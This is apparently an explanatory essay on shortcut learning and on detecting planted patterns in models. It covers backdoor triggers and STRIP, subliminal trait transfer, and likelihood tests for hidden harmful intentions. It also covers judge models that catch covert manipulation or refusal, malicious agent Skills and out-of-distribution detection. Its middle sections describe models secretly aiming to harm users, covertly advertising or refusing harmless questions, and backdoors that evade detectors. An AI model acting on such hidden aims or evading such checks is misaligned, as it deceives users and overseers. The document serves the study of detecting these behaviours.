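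A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, to detect toxic language in CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for each pairing of a label (toxic or harmless) with one of eight identities a comment might mention, such as "Muslim" or "female". BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was 59.0%.

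Keller's employer could compute accuracy separately for thieves and honest staff, with and without detailed logs, but some of these groups might be almost empty. If the company switched on detailed logging only for suspects, it may have no records of thieves with ordinary logs and very few of honest staff with detailed ones. No statistic can make up for the missing records, but the company could obtain some by switching on detailed logging for a random sample of employees.

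### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

Planting a feature shows what can happen, but developers usually don't know which shortcuts their own data contain. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, instead left the images as they were and trained networks to predict something the images should not reveal.

Hill and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to predict from a knee X-ray alone whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded American research project, and numbered over 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

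Luck can't plausibly explain this. If the test data contained, say, 500 patients who avoided beans and 2,000 who did not, the AUC of a model with no predictive power would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so an AUC of 0.63 would be nine standard deviations above 0.5. Hill and colleagues also ruled out "mere chance", but they denied that the networks had found any truth about beans or beer in people's knees.

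According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a summary by the researchers' own institution, the networks relied on cues such as differences between X-ray machines and markers that identified the clinic. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Knowing a patient's clinic can help a model predict whether the patient drinks beer. Suppose two clinics each treat half of the patients, and 30% of patients at the first and 60% at the second avoid beer. A model that recognises only the clinic, and gives everyone at the second a higher score for avoiding beer, would have an AUC of 0.65.

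The researchers tried to remove the shortcuts, but this helped only marginally because the networks then used patterns they hadn't used before. This may be because a clinic can leave many traces in an image, such as its marker, the contrast of its machine and the way its staff position the knee. Painting over the marker removes only one of these, and any of the others may be enough to identify the clinic. Earlier in 2024, Koback, Hill and colleagues, in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had stressed careful preparation of X-rays. The results for beans and beer suggest that preparation alone won't solve the problem.

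Some of the signal may have come from the patients' bodies. Men tend to have larger knees than women and to drink more beer. A network that used bone size would be relying on a real feature of the knee, but it still wouldn't be detecting beer drinking itself. Hill argues that the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender.

Other developers can use the same test. Suppose the canteen's records show which employees are vegetarians. The company trains its usual type of model on the access logs to predict who is vegetarian, and the AUC is 0.70. The logs evidently contain something correlated with diet, perhaps the office or the shift. If its theft model has an AUC of 0.72, the company has little reason to believe it has found anything specific to theft.

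A permutation test would miss this because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the office and the shift, whereas the nonsense label keeps those links. Still, predicting diet successfully doesn't prove that the theft model uses the same traces, and failing to predict it doesn't rule out an artifact in the theft model, because detailed logging of suspects would correlate with theft but not with vegetarianism.

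### Editing a feature out of the input

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a feature by changing that feature in an input, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and comparing the model's outputs for the original and edited inputs. They call the edited input a counterfactual.

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to find suspicious features in text and then test them in this way. Their main example was MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" as when it doesn't. This odds ratio describes the dataset, and a classifier trained on it may or may not use the pattern.

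UNMASK works as follows:

1. A language model receives batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, for instance "the two sentences share more than two words". For MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after UNMASK had removed duplicates and faulty programs.
2. UNMASK checks on one part of the data whether each pattern goes with a label, then repeats the check on another part, which guards against lucky finds. It keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
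3. It looks at examples in which the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does without the pattern.
4. Another language model, GPT-4o, rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The short program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a third language model checks the meaning.
5. UNMASK compares the classifier's confidence in the associated label before and after the edit. A sufficiently large and statistically significant fall counts as reliance on the pattern.

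By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, on six. These are five of the ten:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in confidence (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
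| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "every" or similar in the first, "never", "no" or similar in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one of the ten that neither model was found to rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model need not rely on a strong correlation in the data. But removing this pattern lowered confidence by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing a negation. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm a real effect. RoBERTa's results support the claim better, since its confidence changed by less than three points on the three patterns that only BERT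 relied on.

UNMASK also found patterns in two collections of film reviews, mostly words of praise or criticism such as "superb". Thirteen occurred often enough to test, and by this test BERT relied on none of them. BERT could still be using the word "superb", because the edit has to keep the review positive and so replaces the word with other praise, which supports the same answer. The test therefore measures only whether BERT relies on a pattern for something beyond the meaning that the edit preserves.

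In the comments dataset, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's confidence that a comment was toxic by 66.8 points, the largest fall for any pattern. UNMASK lists these words as a spurious feature, although a toxicity detector arguably should respond to them. As with the signs of resignation in the access logs, whether the words are spurious depends on the model's purpose, which no experiment can determine.

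The edits are also imperfect. Of the 100 the researchers checked, 94 preserved the correct label. If a text contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o normally removed them together, so the fall in confidence is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributed. And UNMASK can't detect a shortcut, such as a writer's style, that doesn't fit into a short program.

The company could delete the extra entries that detailed logging added to Keller's log, while keeping the record of every file she opened. If her score fell from 0.97 to 0.40, the model had relied on the level of detail. The edited log should look like one the ordinary system might have produced. Otherwise the score might change just because the log is unlike anything in the training data.

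### What it takes to correct a shortcut

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting image models that rely on a shortcut. They deliberately made the task difficult by using scarce data and a shortcut that correlated strongly with the label in both the training and validation data.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
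|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from every group | Group labels and examples from every group |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to groups with a high loss | Group labels and examples from every group |
| P-ClArC | Removes the part of the network's internal values that tracks the shortcut | Labels showing which examples contain the shortcut |
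| RR-ClArC | Continues training with a penalty for sensitivity to that part | Labels showing which examples contain the shortcut |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited examples that expose the shortcut to the training data | A teacher who can label the edited examples |

CFKD also edits inputs, but nobody has to name a suspicious feature first. Delzer and Bender illustrate it with a network that classifies photographs of faces as smiling or not. In its training data, smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. A program searches for a small, realistic change to a photograph that makes the network switch from "not smiling" to "smiling". Sometimes the program turns up the corners of the mouth, which is a sensible reason to switch, but sometimes it leaves the mouth alone and makes the watermark bolder. In the watermark case, a teacher labels the edited photograph "not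 smiling", and it joins the training data as an example of a bold watermark without a smile. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in experiments it can be an unbiased model.

The three methods that use explanations of the model (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

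The other four methods need labels that developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore ran each method twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automatic tool that sorted heat maps of the network's decisions into clusters. The tool worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or a group was very small. Small groups also made it hard to choose a method's settings, because the validation data contained so few examples from them.

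These demands would be a serious obstacle for Keller's employer. DFR uses equal numbers of records from all groups, so the size of the smallest group limits how many it can use from the others. If the company knows of 12 thieves with ordinary logs, DFR can use 12 records from each of the four groups, or 48 in total. If it knows of none, DFR and Group DRO can't work. CFKD still could, because it creates the missing kind of example, but it would need an expert who can judge whether an invented log shows a theft.

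UNMASK can partly replace group labels. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava formed groups from the patterns UNMASK found and applied DFR. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy with hand-labelled groups.

DFR produced no similar gain on the sentence pairs. A different method trains the main model alongside a simple one that has access only to the shortcuts. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. But it was much less effective than DFR on the comments, so a developer can't simply adopt the method that did best in someone else's comparison.

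Correction can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Ravuru and Srivastava applied a related method to the comments twice, first with UNMASK's patterns and then with a list of individual words, mostly insults. With UNMASK's patterns, the model did better on harmless comments and worse on toxic ones for all eight identities. For example, it wrongly flagged fewer comments from people who mentioned their religion, but missed more of the abuse directed at them.

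Another option is to clean the data instead of the model. Schnake and colleagues broke their marked digits down into small building blocks, removed the blocks that overlapped most with the mark, and trained networks on the cleaned images. Compared with networks trained on unmarked digits, accuracy on the test data was within 0.7 percentage points for the stripe, within 0.2 points for the signature, and equal for the dotted line. But the researchers had supplied the exact position of the mark. The experiment shows that people can remove a shortcut once they know where it is, but nobody could outline everything in an X-ray that depends on the clinic.

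### Predictive features that people can't see

The model in the knee X-ray experiment relied on artifacts, but a pattern can make no sense to people without being an artifact. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this with an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give a different answer. Delzer and Bender write that such changes can resemble random noise and reveal nothing about the concepts a model relies on. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the changes nevertheless contain useful information:

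1. They took ordinary training photographs and chose a new class for each one at random.
2. They altered each photograph imperceptibly so that an existing network assigned it to the new class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now count as a cat.
3. They labelled each photograph with its new class, so that most of the labels looked wrong to a person.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

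The new network did far better than guessing. The researchers had chosen the new classes at random, so the visible animal was unrelated to the label during training. The network could only have learned about cats from the invisible changes, so these must have contained features that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these features non-robust because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

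These features are not a product of overfitting, because they worked on new photographs. They could still be artifacts, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. The features might belong to cats or to the way somebody collected and compressed the pictures. Researchers would need photographs from a different source to find out which.

The company might face the same question about Keller. Suppose her score of 0.97 depends on the time between her file openings, which was almost exactly 0.8 seconds in every case. No analyst would notice this pattern in a log. It could come from the clock of one log server or from a script that was copying the files. The company could check whether honest employees on the same server show the same gaps, and whether a copying script still produces them on a different server.

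## Experiments with hidden intent: when a planted aim can be read from data

In the shortcut experiments, researchers planted features that imitate accidents of data collection. Researchers can also plant a pattern that serves an aim and then test whether anyone can detect it. They know the aim because they chose it, whereas the company can only guess at Keller's aim.

### Triggers and stubborn predictions

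A backdoor trigger raises confidence in the same way as the coloured patches on cats and dogs. If an attacker adds small yellow squares to training photographs so that 98% of those with a square are labelled "truck", a model that has learned this pattern will give "truck" a probability of about 0.98 for any picture with the square, whatever else it shows. The model behaves normally on pictures without the square, so its score on ordinary test data won't reveal the backdoor.

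Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this indifference to the rest of the picture into a test. They blend the incoming image with various other images and record the model's prediction for each blend. An ordinary photograph of a frog soon stops looking like a frog, so the predictions become uncertain. If the photograph contains a trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer. A standard measure of the uncertainty is entropy:

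H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With ten classes, the maximum entropy is 2.30. A prediction that gives one class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08. If the top class gets only 0.40, the entropy is 1.99. Unusually low entropy across the blends suggests a trigger.

Later attacks evaded STRIP. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports running STRIP on 20 images from one class, with and without the trigger. The two sets had very similar entropies, and STRIP flagged none of the images. The sample is small and the researchers were presenting their own attack, but the result shows that passing STRIP doesn't rule out a trigger.

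A failed test doesn't prove tampering either, because a feature nobody planted, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet pictures, may also outweigh everything else in the input.

The company could try something similar by mixing entries from randomly chosen colleagues into Keller's log and scoring each mixture. If the score stayed near 0.97, a small part of her log would be largely determining the score, and an analyst could look for the entries responsible. Those entries could have come from backup software, a real theft or a colleague with her password.

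### Number lists that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that data can carry a trait without any visible trace. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling it to love a particular animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these lists alone, and it sometimes picked up the teacher's preference. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student asked about its favourite animal answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

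Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Amram (2026) reports in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* that the effect was weak or absent when teacher and student came from different base models.

Researchers still disagree about the conditions under which the effect occurs. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to check on the GPT models. Amram used LoRA but saw no transfer specific to owls. Students of an owl-loving teacher named owls as their favourite animal at most 2% of the time. They were 1.3 to 2.5 times as likely to answer "owl" as comparison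 students, but also about three times as likely to answer "eagle".

When the student does pick up the preference, the lists must contain information about the teacher's instructions. Amram tried to read that information directly from the teacher's output.

### Scoring answers under two descriptions of their author

Amram's preprint uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not gone through the later training that turns it into an assistant. The base model computes how probable an answer is after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and again after a neutral description. The score of the answer is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

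Λ = ln P(answer | harm description, question) − ln P(answer | neutral description, question)

A positive score favours the harm description. The method needs no training and no labelled examples, only the two descriptions and a base model.

Amram wanted answers whose origin was known, so he gave Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a system prompt describing a secret desire to harm the user. The prompt also said that the model had no opportunity to do so and should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed answers that contained words like "harm" or "secret" or that a judge model rated harmful or odd. In separate tests with easy opportunities for harm, the judge rated 5.8% of the model's answers harmful, the same rate as without the secret prompt.

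Single answers reveal little about intent. In one comparison, Amram replaced the neutral description with one of an assistant that secretly wants to become the user's closest friend. Asked about a group member who had done very little work, the model with the harmful prompt advised talking to that person privately. Its answer scored +0.7, meaning it was about twice as probable under the harm description. The model with the friendly prompt advised raising the issue politely with the team, and its answer scored −1.4. Amram looked at many such pairs and found it very hard to see any secret intention in them.

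The evidence accumulates when the scores of several answers are added up. If the scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the AUC for a sum of k answers is

AUC(k) = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a harmful prompt against no hidden prompt, one answer gives an AUC of 0.62. The formula then predicts 0.95 for 30 answers, close to the 0.94 that Amram measured.

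For comparison, Amram showed GPT-4.1 and Olmo 3 Instruct both system prompts and asked which one had produced each answer. On the harmful prompt they reached AUCs of only 0.48 and 0.36. These are results for 30 answers or number lists at a time:

| Hidden prompts compared | Material | Base model's AUC | Higher AUC of the two prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm, none | Answers | 0.94 | 0.48 |
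| Secret harm, secret friendship | Answers | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Secret harm, secret friendship | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Love of owls, love of trains | Answers | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Love of owls, love of trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls, love of eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Love of owls, none | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.21 |

When Amram shuffled the labels, the base model's AUCs for 30 answers still spanned about 0.3, so values between roughly 0.35 and 0.65 are compatible with guessing. The 0.52 for the two secret intentions on numbers means the method found nothing there. In the last row, Olmo 3 Instruct scored 0.02, so it ranked the two sources the wrong way round almost every time. An auditor without labelled examples could not know that the model's verdicts needed reversing.

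The answers contain more evidence than the base model extracts. Olmo 3 Instruct reached an AUC of 0.97 for secret harm from a single answer when it computed the likelihoods itself using the real system prompts, but scored 0.36 when asked for a verdict. As with token-based and stated confidence, a model's probabilities can contain information that its answer to a direct question lacks.

### What the likelihood score responds to

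Amram also tried a generic description, in which the assistant has a hidden intention that it never reveals. It separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.95, and the owl-lover's answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 1.00, although the owl-lover had no hidden intention and its prompt told it to show its love of owls. When Amram compared the owl-lover's answers directly with the harmful ones, the owl-lover's almost always looked more like the product of a hidden intention. The generic description mostly detects that somebody gave the model a system prompt, so a high AUC in this experiment doesn't mean that the base model has recognised malice.

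Specific descriptions do better, but the auditor has to think of the right one. The descriptions of animal-lovers barely separated secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones, so the result depends on what the description contains. With six candidate prompts and ten answers, the base model picked the correct prompt 50% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Amram had to leave out a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gives it the highest likelihood for almost anything an assistant writes. The strength of the evidence for a secret aim therefore depends on how the auditor words the innocent alternative, much as it did for the walker in the corridor.

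The wording of the system prompts matters too. When Amram replaced the long prompts about owls and trains with milder or shorter ones, the AUC for telling them apart fell to between 0.59 and 0.77. On ordinary answers, the base model could no longer distinguish owl-loving prompts from eagle-loving ones once the prompts forbade any mention of the animals (AUC 0.56). Its earlier success probably depended partly on vocabulary or style.

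The scores also greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose 30 answers add up to a score of 20 in favour of secret harm. If that score is read as a log-likelihood ratio, the odds are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. Amram fitted a correction on answers of known origin, which for this comparison multiplies the sum by 0.19 and subtracts 2.13. This reduces the score to 1.67, or odds of about 5 to 1. After the same correction, a score of 10 would slightly favour no hidden prompt.

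The summed scores ranked the cases very well, but the confidence they implied gave an average log loss of 2.12, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. An auditor can correct this by giving the suspect model each candidate prompt, scoring the results and fitting a correction to them, which reduced the loss to 0.35. Corrections fitted on a different model or a different pair of prompts didn't carry over. The 0.35 is also a best case, because a model that acquired its aim in training may not write like one that has just received it in a prompt.

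Amram also fine-tuned student models on the secretly harmful answers. The base model could still distinguish these students from those of an ordinary teacher (0.94), but they were no more harmful than the ordinary teacher's students in the tests with easy opportunities. They kept a trace of the teacher's prompt but showed no sign of the aim it described, so the score is better evidence of where a text came from than of what the model that wrote it will do.

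All the models that wrote the answers or scored them by likelihood had about 7 billion parameters, and they came from two families. Results in the second family, Qwen2.5, were similar overall. Amram works alone, with Claude assisting in the experiments and drafting, and has already had to correct the comparison once. An earlier version featured owls against eagles on number lists, but when Amram questioned the prompted models more fairly, they matched the base model on that task. Amram has published the code, and a replication by another team would be very useful.

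To test the AI assistant that files Keller's access requests, the company would need about 30 of the assistant's justifications, a written description of the suspected aim, and a realistic alternative, such as an assistant told to be brief. Testing only for "a hidden intention" would risk flagging every assistant that had received instructions.

### Searching without a specific suspicion

An auditor often doesn't know which aim to describe. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr studied this situation in *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), using ten categories of "hidden intentions", such as covert advertising, false claims of expertise and inducing guilt. Their term covers more than aims, because it includes habits that a model picks up in training without anybody wanting them.

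Srivastav and colleagues first looked for examples in publicly available models. In one, a small DeepSeek model was asked to compare two makes of car for a buyer who wanted something cheap, and its answer included the phrase "Cheapskate Chevrolet". They count this as commercial manipulation, but a model that small may have just garbled the word "cheap".

For the main experiment, they created examples whose origin they knew. They set up two small models to show each pattern on one topic and behave normally otherwise. One version refused harmless questions about pizza and another refused those about plants. One promoted Mercedes cars and another Lenovo laptops. This gave 4,000 prompts with answers, half of them containing a pattern.

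Simple classifiers trained on one topic did well on new answers about that topic. On the other topic, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.15 for several categories. They also flagged many harmless answers that resembled manipulative ones, such as a neutral reply to a question about what extremists believe. The classifiers had largely learned a shortcut, which was to recognize the topic on which the pattern appeared in training.

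Srivastav and colleagues then used large language models as judges. They gave each judge the definition of the correct category, all ten definitions, or only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless answers the judge flagged, and the second is the share of manipulative answers it missed:

| Judge | Correct definition | All ten definitions | No definitions |
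|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% / 12% | 29% / 9% | 19% / 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% / 18% | 21% / 18% | 10% / 27% |
| o3 | 10% / 22% | 13% / 33% | 3% / 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% / 7% | Not tested | 66% / 2% |

Without definitions, o3 missed half of the manipulative answers and Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative answers. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between categories. GPT-4.1 caught 77% of deliberately vague answers with the definition of vagueness and 4% without it. Some of the false alarms may be correct, because an answer can contain a second kind of manipulation that isn't in its label.

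These figures come from a test in which half the answers were manipulative. If only 100 answers in 100,000 were manipulative, GPT-4.1 without definitions would catch about 80 of them and flag about 19,000 harmless answers, for a precision of 0.4%. o3 would catch 48 and flag about 3,000 harmless answers, for a precision of 1.6%.

Even a perfect test score may not show that a judge is accurate enough. Given the right definition, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on invented consensus ("most people think..."), including on the 200 harmless answers. But a judge with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 200 harmless answers, and only about 6% of its flags on the 100,000 answers would be correct.

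Pooling answers helps here, as it did for Amram, provided the pattern is frequent. If a model manipulates in every answer and GPT-4.1's errors are independent, GPT-4.1 would flag about 24 of 30 answers, compared with 6 of 30 from a harmless model. If the model manipulates in one answer out of 1,000, a sample of 30 has a 97% chance of containing no manipulative answers.

Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as easier than real audits, because the manipulation was overt and fitted a known category. Amram's answers were far subtler, but the auditor already had the right description. In both studies, detection depended heavily on having a specific hypothesis about what the author wanted.

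### How researchers label intent

Outside such experiments, people have to decide which examples count as intentional. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues asked trained annotators to judge 1,600 news articles for *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026). Before any discussion, two annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether an article was disinformation but only about 65% of the time on its aims. Part of the gap may exist because annotators could assign any combination of five aims, such as promoting anti-scientific views or undermining international alliances.

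The annotators worked from the articles, without access to the writers' plans. They also labelled aims only in articles they had already classed as disinformation, on the assumption that credible articles have no malicious aim. A model trained on these labels can therefore score well by recognising false claims or certain topics. A program that only counted words reached an F1 of 0.60 for anti-scientific aims, compared with 0.74 for the best language model.

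Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, keep the claim of malice apart from the evidence for it. They collected records about Skills, installable packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do. A malicious Skill might steal passwords, but a Skill can also be dangerous because its developer was careless. The researchers sorted 182,699 records from 13 public sources under five intent labels:

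| Label | Records | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8,779 | Intentional malicious or unauthorised behaviour |
| Vulnerable | 1,451 | A weakness others could exploit, without enough evidence of malice |
| Harmful or dual-use | 139 | Potential for harm, but not an intentionally malicious Skill |
| Benign | 142,490 | Normal or safe behaviour |
| Uncertain | 29,840 | A suspicious sign too weak for any other label |

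Each record has separate fields for where the Skill came from, how strong the evidence is, and the source of that evidence, which can be human review, running the code, inspecting the text, an automated scanner, or researchers who built the attack themselves. If a scanner's "malicious" verdict is the only evidence, the record stays "uncertain". Automated scanners were the only basis for 93% of the labels, and Wang and colleagues used none of these as examples of malice in their benchmark. They also left out 34 texts that some sources had labelled malicious and others benign, since no detector that reads only the text could have matched both labels.

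The cleaned benchmark contains 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign Skills. Wang and colleagues trained a word-based classifier on some sources and tested it on others. It flagged 95.6% of the malicious Skills but also 62.4% of the benign ones, compared with 9.4% of benign ones when they mixed all the sources before splitting the data. The classifier mistook harmless Skills in unfamiliar styles for attacks. A flag on a Skill from a new source therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.956/0.624, or about 1.5. SkillFortify, a commercial-style scanner, flagged 25.3% of malicious and 49.9% of benign Skills, so on this test its flag was evidence that a Skill was benign.

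Keller's employer could adopt the same separation. Its records have only three labels, theft, carelessness and ordinary work, so a week that merely made somebody suspicious had to go under one of them. A theft label might rest on a confession, on recovered files or on a manager's hunch, and the model learned from all of them equally. If the company added a field for the evidence, it could retrain the model on only the well-supported cases and see whether Keller still scores 0.97.

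Sometimes a label also depends on which agent receives the input. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that a request to analyse the text of an attack is legitimate for a security agent, but a travel agent that followed the same text would be failing at its job. They divide requests into benign, out of scope (an innocent request to the wrong agent), abusive (a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent) and malicious (an attempt to attack).

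The researchers fixed the label of each of the benchmark's 887 examples before a language model wrote the text. A detector given the agent's raw configuration reached an average F1 of 45% across the four labels. With a structured summary of the agent's purpose and limits, it reached 79%, and its F1 for out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%. The same team designed the benchmark and the summaries, which may favour their approach.

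An access log is similarly incomplete. Opening 400 contracts in a week is normal for an auditor and strange for a graphic designer, but Keller's log doesn't include her job description or the instructions her manager gave her on Monday.

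## Checks for unfamiliar inputs

Keller's log may also come from a source missing from the training records, such as the newly acquired subsidiary with its nightly backup software. The company can't tell this from the 0.97, so it needs a separate check, called out-of-distribution detection.

A detector computes one number from each input and compares it with a threshold. Developers rarely have examples of the foreign inputs the detector will receive, so they set the threshold using familiar ones, for instance so that 95% of held-out records pass. They then test the detector on foreign inputs and measure the share that also pass. This share, known as FPR@95, should be close to zero.

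In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways inputs can be foreign. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer is still among the model's classes, as when the company changes its log format. In a semantic shift, none of the classes fits, as when an employee sabotages files instead of stealing them. Ideally, a model would still classify the reformatted log correctly and decline to classify the sabotage. A record that is merely rare fits neither category. The thief who photographed his screen behaved unusually, but his record came from the same source as the others.

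### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top class. The detector flags an input if this score is low, so Keller's 0.97 would pass. Li and colleagues note that this score is still competitive with much more complex ones on standard benchmarks.

The energy score keeps information that softmax throws away. It is the logarithm of the softmax denominator (the energy itself is the same number with a minus sign):

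score = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Keller's class scores of 6.0, 2.0 and 1.5 give an energy score of 6.03. Class scores of −6.0, −10.0 and −10.5 give the same confidence of 0.971, but an energy score of −5.97. If nearly all familiar weeks have energy scores between 4 and 8, a detector would flag the second case. It would miss an unfamiliar input that produces large class scores. A ReLU network can easily produce such scores far from its training data.

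Other detectors measure distance. Just before a network computes its class scores, it has turned the input into a list of numbers, its features. The detector records the average features μ of each class in the training data, along with a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features h, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class centre and keeps the smallest:

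D² = minimum over classes of (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, this means expressing each difference in standard deviations, squaring it and adding up the results.

The last approach is to train several models separately, from different random starting values, and see whether they agree. The training data push them towards similar answers on familiar inputs but constrain them less elsewhere. A common measure uses entropy, H:

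disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H of the individual predictions

Suppose two models each estimate the probability that a log shows theft. If both return 0.5, their average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.693, so the disagreement is zero and the log is ambiguous. If one returns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. If both return 0.97, the disagreement is zero, whether or not the log is familiar.

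### A confident score on a distant input

Suppose a simplified model uses two features, after-hours work and the number of files opened, both measured in standard deviations. In the training data, after-hours work averages 0 in ordinary weeks and 4 in theft weeks. The number of files averages 0 in both. If the features are bell-shaped and uncorrelated, and the two kinds of week are equally common, the best possible model has log odds of 4 × (after-hours work − 2) for theft. It ignores the number of files, which doesn't help separate the two kinds of week.

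| | A familiar week | Keller's week |
|---|---|---|
| After-hours work | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Files opened | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Confidence in theft | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Squared distance to the theft centre | 1.5 | 82.3 |
| Squared distance to the ordinary centre | 8.5 | 89.2 |

About 95% of the training weeks in each class lie within a squared distance of 6.0 from that class's centre. Keller's week, with the backup software opening files all night, is far outside both classes, yet the model's confidence is the same as for the familiar week. An energy score wouldn't change either if it were computed from class scores that don't depend on the number of files. Several models would also agree with one another if they had all learned not to use that number.

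Distance works here because the number of files is among the features the detector measures. A neural network learns features that separate its own classes, so its earlier layers may discard such information. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

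### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

Modeling the inputs themselves seems more direct, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. In this method, a generative model learns a probability density over whole images, and a detector flags any image with a low density.

A generative model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the density of an average house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average CIFAR-10 test image.

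Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in two other types of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. Stopping the training earlier would not have prevented it. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density, so the reversal did not occur in both directions.

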